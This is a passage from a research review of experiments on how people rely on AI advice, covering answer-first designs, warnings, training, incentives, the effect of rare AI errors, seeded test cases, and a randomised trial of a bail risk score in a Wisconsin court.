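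On the reasoning questions, people who had to work out the recommended answer for themselves followed 37% of wrong advice, compared with 56% for people who saw the answer. They also followed less of the right advice, 58% against 66%, but that difference was not significant. The drop in reliance on good advice was clearer in the jar task. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people who had to finish the calculation themselves relied on 67% of helpful advice instead of 91%, and on 57% of unhelpful advice instead of 85%. Many seem to have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort.

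Physicians in a more recent experiment gained nothing overall from answering first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 people, 18 of them final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before each sound. The other half classified each sound alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Here, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

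Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The answer-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse, so tiredness or harder sounds are unlikely to explain the decline. In the last block, that group's final answers were less accurate than its initial ones. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong, so some participants must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's.

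The two groups were about equally accurate over all four blocks (p = 0.716), and the order made no detectable difference to accuracy in the skin-disease experiments by Xu and colleagues either. In the last block, the answer-first group was right on 52% of sounds and the other group on 65%. There were only two possible answers, so the groups agreed with the wrong recommendation on 48% and 35% of sounds. The standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the 12.5-point gap. The data therefore don't establish that answering first did harm, but they suggest that any benefit in that block was small.

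The uncertainty is greater for the earlier blocks, where the AI was still partly reliable. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Schlicker and colleagues also report accuracy for each block instead of how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear whether answering first made anyone reject good advice. In the last block, the recordings also came with images of other heart sounds. The mismatch was meant as an extra clue that the system had failed, but it may have confused people.

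Only six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability when describing the experiment afterwards, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In the answer-first group, people became less confident in their first answers even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If they are right, answering first helps only people who are willing to defend their answer.

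### Warnings and instructions

A warning is the easiest intervention to add, since it may need only one sentence on the screen. It could lead people to check output they would otherwise have accepted, or to revise an exaggerated idea of how good the system is. But if a warning appears beside every answer, people can't use it to tell which answers are wrong.

In the hiring experiment *Check the box!*, 93 people, most of them psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another group read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

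The warning about errors led to somewhat more checking. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15 pages of applicant details, compared with 8 in the control group (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.7 to 13.1). For the second job, they spent more time than the control group reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But only four of 18 measures of checking differed significantly, and for both jobs warned participants spent less time on the applicants' overview pages.

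More checking did not detectably improve the warned participants' choices. They picked an average of 4.4 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.1 for the first job and 4.5 for the second. These scores were so close to the maximum that the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement. Warned participants did rate their own decisions more highly, but two of the four questions behind that rating were about how thoroughly they had checked. The article nevertheless recommends warnings to improve decision quality.

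The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible (3.5 on a five-point scale, against 2.6 in the control group), but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. Across all participants, those who checked more chose better, with correlations of up to 0.49. But conscientious people may both check more and judge applicants better, so this does not show that making people check would improve their choices.

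Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer like the ones chatbots often carry. Below every piece of advice, they told people to verify the information because the model might not know their full situation. On the law-school questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed 44% of wrong advice instead of 56%, and 71% of right advice instead of 66%. This is one of the few results where both rates moved in the desired direction.

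Bo and colleagues judged the interventions by dividing how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice. That ratio can rise when people merely become more cautious. In the earlier example of a warning that left discrimination unchanged, the ratio would have risen from 1.7 to about 1.85. With the disclaimer, however, the discrimination score d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.70, so the people who saw it were better at telling right advice from wrong.

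However, this result is fragile. It is based on two questions, and the improvement in the ratio was only just significant (p = 0.04). The other 11 comparisons of that ratio across the interventions and tasks, including the disclaimer's effect on the jars, were not significant. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve final accuracy on the law-school questions. Only 36% of first answers to these questions were right, so people who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer of their own.

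*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with a much easier task. People decided whether a fictional patient had a disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. In the first experiment, 175 students used an AI system that made systematic mistakes. Those who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time.

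The third experiment had 243 participants and a group without AI. Participants classified 60 samples, then another 25 without AI. The table shows how often they made errors on samples where the AI was wrong, and how often they did so after the AI was gone.

| | With the AI available | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, warning | 32% | 15% |
| Warning, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

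The warning barely protected people while they were using the AI. It helped more afterwards, when it halved the gap between people who had used the AI and people who never had. This later benefit matters because participants had apparently learned to make the AI's mistakes themselves. The experiment had no group with neither AI nor a warning, but people without AI made so few errors that a warning could hardly have changed their accuracy.

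Being sceptical could hardly have hurt these participants' accuracy, because anyone who ignored the AI completely would still have classified about 95% of the samples correctly. When people are less sure of the answer, telling them to be sceptical can backfire. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people who either sorted geometric forms by rules they had to work out or judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. Each person did the task alone, then again at least a day later with simulated AI advice.

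Half of the participants, chosen at random, read an instruction to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice. They performed worse than those who read neutral information. The advice became less accurate for part of the experiment, yet afterwards both groups reported more trust in it and less distrust than before. The general instruction to be sceptical does not seem to have helped people notice when the advice became less accurate.

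### Training

Training goes further than a warning by teaching people how an AI system works, what kinds of mistakes it makes and how to check its output. Some courses also have people practise on examples. If training teaches people to recognise particular errors, it could improve their discrimination between correct and incorrect output instead of just making them cautious.

All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and all 72 in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on AI, so neither trial can show whether training works. Physicians in the first trial lost 14 points to faulty advice. If untrained physicians would have lost 28, the training halved the harm. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it made physicians more vulnerable, perhaps by encouraging them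 to use the AI. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it randomised only the errors in the advice. To test the training, researchers would have to randomly assign some physicians to go without it.

Comparing people who already know more about AI with people who know less is a poor substitute for testing the effect of training. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as medical experience or confidence.

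Puppart and Aru ran a very small randomised trial with an untrained group. In Estonia, 19 students in their last year of school read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Another 17 read only a general introduction. The training text took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The students then solved eight mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

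| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 81% | 56% |
| AI-literacy text | 63% | 49% |

The text reduced acceptance of correct recommendations by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 33). It reduced acceptance of incorrect ones by an estimated 7 points, with an interval from a drop of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so a substantial benefit is still possible. But the gap between the two acceptance rates narrowed from 25 points to 14, so there is no sign that the students became better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

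Two features of the trial complicate this result. Puppart and Aru excluded five students for reading the AI-literacy text in less than 30 seconds. This removed the least attentive students from only the training group, which would normally make the training look better than it was. Rejecting a recommendation was also unusually risky in these puzzles. The researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the list of options, so a student who rejected a correct recommendation could only choose a wrong answer.

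Puppart and Aru cite two experiments in which other short texts worked better. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, a warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Both experiments used simulated AI systems. Telling people when a particular system fails gives them something to look for, which a general account of ChatGPT's limitations may not.

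Longer instruction may also help, but the evidence is weaker. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop on AI improved how school students handled a language model in a science task. They had to notice when a suggested prompt left out necessary information, judge whether the model's answer was adequate and decide whether to ask a follow-up question. These skills are closer to what people need in practice than accepting or rejecting a fixed recommendation. But class schedules, not random assignment, determined who attended. Before the workshop, the two groups gave similar answers about their use of AI, but they may have differed in scientific ability. The test came only two days after the workshop, so it can't show whether the effect lasted longer.

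A larger randomised trial measured intentions instead of behaviour. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues analysed data from 592 Australian adults without a university education. Some watched an animation or saw a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both formats lowered people's stated intention to ask questions in higher-risk situations. Asking fewer risky questions may be sensible, but people who intend to do so may be no better at recognising a wrong answer.

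None of these three studies tested professionals, but they show that an untrained comparison group is feasible, even in schools. For training as short as reading a text, the clearest randomised finding so far is that it made students follow correct advice less often, in a sample of 36.

### Incentives

Paying people for right answers gives them a reason to check AI output, and penalizing wrong answers gives them a reason to admit they don't know. Many experiments offer a bonus for accuracy, but an experiment that offers it to every participant can't show what effect it has.

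Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied payment and access to AI. In their five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose details that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model in the experiments, got wrong almost every time.

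Two experiments without payment tested access to AI alone. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. Those who could ask the AI declined only 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. One of these had 843 participants and reminded them of the payment at every question:

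| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people with AI more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave more right answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. At these rates, the average participant would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it.

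These experiments have all four groups of the two-by-two design, so they can separate better use of AI from greater effort in general. In the experiment in the table, payment raised the share of right answers by 5.5 percentage points with AI and lowered it by 0.9 points without AI. The effect seems specific to how people used the AI. The pattern was the same in an experiment that showed the AI's answer automatically, with a gain of 7 points with AI and none without it. But in the first experiment with payment, the share of right answers rose by 7 points with AI and 6 points without it, so most of the gain with AI may have come from people trying harder.

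Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments. Payment raised that willingness slightly or not at all, with or without AI, and access to AI lowered it sharply whether or not people were paid.

In the experiment where payment also helped people without AI, measuring confidence may have changed how people behaved. Participants rated their confidence after every answer, and those with neither AI nor payment declined only 17% of the questions, about half as many as in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question had encouraged guessing, so they dropped it afterwards. Among unpaid participants in that experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, even though people with AI were right much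 less often.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people's readiness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't follow, because the participants didn't know the advice was wrong. With equal rewards and penalties, anyone who is more than 50% sure gains on average by answering. Participants' experience with other chatbots may have given them grounds for that much confidence. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly. The experiments show that people rarely spotted the chatbot's errors, but not that they trusted AI more than was reasonable.

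Accountability is another kind of incentive. In a 2000 study cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy. The responsibility notice in *Check the box!* had no such effect, perhaps because it told people only that they would have to explain their decision, not that anyone would judge whether it was right.

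Since the AI was almost always wrong, the film questions can't show how payment affects the use of correct advice. Asking the AI less often would lower people's accuracy if it were more accurate than they were. Suppose the AI had been right on 80% of the questions, and people followed it whenever they asked and were right on 27% of the questions they answered without it. The same drop in requests, from 5.3 to 4.5 of the six questions, would then have lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

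## Why laboratory estimates may not hold at work

The benefit of a reliance intervention depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in most experiments the researchers choose that rate. Suppose a forced delay makes people more cautious about an AI system's advice on yes-or-no questions. They accept 40% of its wrong advice instead of 50%, but also 85% of its right advice instead of 90%. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, the delay changes their accuracy by this many percentage points:

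10e − 5(1 − e)

The first term counts the wrong answers that people now avoid, and the second counts the right answers that they now reject. If half the advice is wrong, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If a third is wrong, the two terms cancel out. If 5% is wrong, accuracy falls by 4.25 points. At that error rate, accuracy would fall by 2.25 points even if the delay stopped people from accepting any wrong advice, because so little of the advice is wrong.

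In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and cognitive forcing raised accuracy by about 1 point overall. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of questions, the same effects on right and wrong advice would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. That figure depends on an estimated drop in accuracy when the advice was right, and the drop may be due to chance.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but at work one missed error may do more damage than many needless checks. A radiologist who rejects a correct rating of "harmless" brings a healthy woman back for more tests, while one who accepts an incorrect rating of "harmless" leaves a cancer untreated. The last column of the table shows how many times worse accepting an error must be than rejecting a right answer for the delay to be worthwhile.

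| Share of advice that is wrong | Change in accuracy | Accepted error must be worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.5 points | 0.5 |
| 33% | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | −0.5 points | 1.2 |
| 5% | −4.25 points | 9.5 |
| 1% | −4.85 points | 49.5 |

A hospital that considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a needless recall should therefore want the delay if the error rate is 5%, but not if it is 1%.

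### Error rates in experiments and in screening

Most experiments on reliance belong in the upper rows of the table. The advice was wrong in half the cases in the trial of physicians in Pakistan and in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, it was wrong in 23% of cases. The automation in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* was wrong 40%, 25% or 10% of the time.

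In the mammography experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the suggestions shown to radiologists were wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases (30%). The radiologists first read ten training cases on which every suggestion was right, which may have encouraged them to trust the suggestions. No real AI system produced the suggestions, so the researchers decided how often they were wrong and in what way. *Augmentation or erosion* classes evidence from simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of an effect in practice.

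Real screening has a very different mix of cases. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America involves three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested a commercial AI system that flagged 69% of cancers and 4% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women with four cancers, this system would flag about three of the cancers and 40 healthy women. It would be wrong on about 4% of mammograms overall, but more than 90% of its "suspicious" ratings would be wrong, compared with roughly one in 800 of its "harmless" ratings. An experiment with equal numbers of false alarms and missed cancers can't show how an intervention would work for either kind of rating in real screening.

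Dratsch and colleagues' results can be recalculated for a lower error rate. The very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. They would therefore be right on 71% of all mammograms if 30% of suggestions were wrong, and on 81% if 4% were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy would rise from 62% to 77%. This calculation assumes that radiologists would treat each wrong suggestion the same way even if they rarely saw one, which research on attention gives good reason to doubt.

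### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People's detection of rare events also declines the longer they have to keep watching, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

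Professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

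The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder for patients they believe to be real. They think rarity mainly changes how willing radiologists are to report a problem. False alarms were also less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference was not significant.

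Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a larger gap with 758 mammograms, half of them from women who had cancer. The original screening radiologists had detected 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three radiologists reading without AI in the study detected 81% and cleared 67%. These three were different people from the original readers and had no earlier images for comparison, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole gap.

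When the study radiologists read the mammograms again with AI, detection fell to 75%. They missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI shifted readers towards its own rates of detection and false alarms. If so, AI could have the opposite effect on detection in real screening. The AI detects 69% of cancers, so moving towards its rate would lower detection for readers who start at 81% and raise it for readers who start at 61%. The study didn't test AI in real screening.

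A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because when each student is more likely than not to miss a cell, the majority is even more likely to miss it.

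The rare targets in these studies were cancers and other things people searched for, not AI errors. Research on older automation provides more direct evidence. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. A laboratory study with frequent errors therefore probably overstates how many errors reviewers would catch at work. It may not overstate the benefit of an intervention, because reviewers who catch fewer errors have more room to improve.

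### Paying for vigilance

Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon argue that better AI also makes it more expensive for employers to motivate careful reviewing. Suppose a proper check of an AI rating takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct final decision. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, a check corrects the decision in 20% of cases, so a $5 bonus makes checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check corrects the decision in only 0.8% of cases, so the bonus has to be $125.

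Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. With a simple bonus like this one, the necessary payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes can slow the growth, but if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final decisions, the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation might therefore rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

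This mathematical model does not measure how reviewers behave. In Yin and colleagues' version, workers know the AI's error rate and weigh only money against effort. A radiologist also cares about her patients, her reputation and the risk of a lawsuit, any of which could keep her checking the AI's work without a bonus.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the related prediction that people try less hard when the AI is better. 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the quality of the AI each recruiter used and told them how good it was. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more automatically.

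The evidence that recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the original paper's regression that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with an AI that was 85% accurate, 75.4% with one that was 75% accurate, and 72.3% without AI. Recruiters with the better AI did significantly worse only on a measure that included their confidence, with a p-value just under 0.05. Besides the accuracy figures, the descriptions of the AIs differed in wording. The better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Collins also points out that recruiters would have done best by following the better AI every time.

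### Errors, people and systems

Even when errors in an experiment occur at a realistic rate, they may differ from the errors a model makes at work. Researchers often plant errors, which can be too easy to catch if no real model would make them, or too hard if they appear in confident text where a real model would have hedged. In a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Reviewing messages is closer to office work than answering a yes-or-no question, but the study didn't measure how many of the model's own mistakes the physicians would have caught.

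Participants in laboratory studies often differ from the people who do the job. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people with experience of the field or of AI. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI. Experts may be harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. However, each group gave only 30 such ratings, and in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment even very experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Results from novices therefore can't simply be scaled down to estimate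 the effect on experts.

Comparisons between tasks have the same weakness. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading AI lowered performance by 17 percentage points among non-experts judging art and by 7 points in a professional dermatology task. The difference may be due to experience or to the tasks themselves, and the paper presents the comparison only as descriptive.

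In most experiments, mistakes have no real consequences. *What's the Difference?* (2026) tested self-diagnosis with fictional cases and scripted AI answers, and warns in its discussion that people may act differently when the health problem is their own. People could check AI answers more when mistakes have consequences, but less when they have a real workload to get through. A single short session also leaves little time for carryover to build up.

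Several of the experiments on explanations used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which stronger models have since replaced. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot. With fewer errors, interventions that make AI output more persuasive would do better, and those that make people cautious would do worse. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points with an AI that was right 73% of the time. If the effects on right and wrong advice stayed the same, the gain would be 5.7 points with an AI that was right 95% of the time.

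### Seeding errors into real work

In a laboratory, researchers can know the right answers and control how often the AI is wrong, both of which are hard to do at work. Dell'Acqua had recruiters judge people who had taken an international test of adult skills, because in ordinary hiring nobody knows how good the rejected applicants were. Researchers can also make errors common enough to measure separately how people treat right and wrong output. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, a trial of the median size in Wang and Baiocchi's review, with about 2,500 decisions, would contain about 25 errors, far too few to tell whether an intervention helped people catch them.

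Seeding could combine these advantages with realistic conditions. A hospital would mix old cases with known diagnoses into its radiologists' normal work, including some that the AI had got wrong. Suppose 40 radiologists each read 5,000 images a year and one image in 200 is a seeded error. The hospital would have 1,000 known errors a year, but each radiologist would see only about one every two weeks. The hospital could randomly assign radiologists to work with or without an explanation or a delay, and measure the effect on how often they catch errors nearly as rare as real ones. It would also have to seed cases that the AI got right, to check whether the intervention made people reject good advice.

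Evans and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They gave the inserted cases fictitious names and histories and blocked them from official reports. Radiologists who tried to file an abnormal finding for one of these cases learned that it was a test. All 14 radiologists had consented to the study, and none reported recognising an inserted case as out of place. The insertions raised the frequency of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which Evans and colleagues thought too small a change to affect the results.

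More frequent seeding would change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers searched noisy images for letters or tumour-like spots. The study compared having two people view each image with adding known targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with the spots, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one did not convincingly improve. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the known-answer images showed one than when a fifth did.

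An organisation may want that extra wariness. Yin and colleagues propose encouraging it by seeding errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of cases contain a seeded error and the bonus is $25, the $1 check from the earlier example pays for itself however accurate the AI is. But a programme that seeds errors in 5% of cases can't also show how people would behave if errors were much rarer.

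The seeded errors must also resemble the AI's own. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered output may look unnatural, and corrected mistakes exclude those that nobody noticed, which are probably the hardest to catch. Researchers can find some of these unnoticed mistakes in cancer screening, where a later diagnosis can reveal an error that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

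## Field experiments and natural experiments with professionals

Field studies follow professionals through their ordinary work, where a mistake can harm someone and the AI system makes its own errors rather than ones planted by researchers. They can also run for months, long enough for habits to form. But they offer less control than laboratory studies. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, or tell whether the decision was right. A trial may include thousands of cases but only one decision-maker. The same people often decide cases with and without AI, so what they learn from the AI on one case can affect how they decide the next.

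In a natural experiment, an accident or a rule change replaces random assignment. Such events can expose professionals to serious AI errors that researchers could not ethically introduce. But accidents rarely affect cases at random, so the affected and unaffected cases may differ in other ways.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person must deposit money to be released before trial (cash bail) or only has to sign a promise to return (a signature bond). A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score three risks: that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

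*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that assigned the tool by case number. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them in even-numbered cases, and no printout in odd-numbered ones. The early data cover 1,891 people, 948 with the printout and 943 without.

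At first sight, the tool made no difference. The judge gave signature bonds to 74.4% of people with the printout and 74.8% of people without it. But staff had calculated the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the tool's in both groups:

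| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Set cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Agreed with the tool overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The tool raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others, and the two changes cancelled out in the overall bail rate. The cases without the printout serve as an unaided arm and show that the judge would have agreed with the tool about 70% of the time anyway. Without that comparison, the 75.5% agreement rate would have looked like heavy reliance.

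### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether the tool improved decisions, researchers need to count two kinds of mistake. The judge may give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Only the first kind appears in the records, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

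Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around it. Because assignment was random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either got one, and the records show their good behaviour, or got unnecessary cash bail. If the tool increases the first share, it must reduce the second by the same amount:

unnecessary bail with the tool − unnecessary bail without it = good releases without the tool − good releases with it

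Researchers can observe everything on the right-hand side. They still don't know how often the judge sets unnecessary bail, but they can estimate how much the tool changes that rate. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new crimes illustrate the calculation:

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

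Unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 percentage points and releases that ended in a new crime fell by 1.1 points, so mistakes fell by just under 2 points in total. But a rough 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from 9 points fewer mistakes to more than 5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for differences between the people arrested, found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three risks. They call their results an illustration of the method, since the data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. The trial shows that the tool influenced the judge slightly, but not whether the decisions got better or worse.

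The calculation assumes that the tool affects behaviour only through the bail decision. The judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. If the printout led to more monitoring, and monitoring prevented crimes, the two groups would not be comparable in the way the formula requires. The calculation also assumes no carryover between cases. Imai and colleagues tested for carryover and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the test may have had too little power to detect it.

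Another weakness is the definition of a mistake. It treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the crime. Imai and colleagues therefore distinguish three types of case:

- **Safe:** the person commits no crime, whatever the judge decides.
- **Preventable:** the person commits a crime only if released.
- **Risky:** the person commits a crime either way, for example in custody.

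A helpful tool should make the judge more lenient in safe cases and stricter in preventable ones. Nobody can tell which type a given person is, but the judge's decisions can change the overall crime rate only through preventable cases, because the other people behave the same either way. So if the tool lowers crime, it must have made the judge stricter in preventable cases.

To estimate how much stricter, Imai and colleagues had to assume that they had recorded everything that influences both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour. This is doubtful, because defence lawyers sometimes tell the judge about a person's job or family. The researchers therefore checked how far their results would change if the assumption were wrong. They found what they call only suggestive evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with high-risk men.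 About 400 of the 1,891 people were women.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how it would have done, because most of its disagreements with the judge provide evidence about its accuracy. In the cases without the printout, the judge disagreed with the tool 284 times. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the records show how the person behaved. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Assuming the best and then the worst about those 89 cases gives a range for the tool's error rate.

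Even with this uncertainty, following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. If the concern is violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable if one unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one release that ends in violence. If the concern is missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63 times as bad as one release that ends in a missed date. Below these thresholds, the data do not show which is better. Llama 3, a language model given the same information as the tool, was also harsher than the judge, though newer models might produce different results.

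So this judge's overrides seem to have spared some people unnecessary bail. But the trial included only one judge, and others may be less skilled. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions by many judges, though the algorithm was not randomly assigned. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The Dane County judge could belong to the other 10%, or the Wisconsin tool could be easier to improve on. More cases from the same courtroom would not settle this.

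In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges rarely change their decisions because of a score, the score can do little good or harm, whatever its quality.

### When the wrong scores appeared

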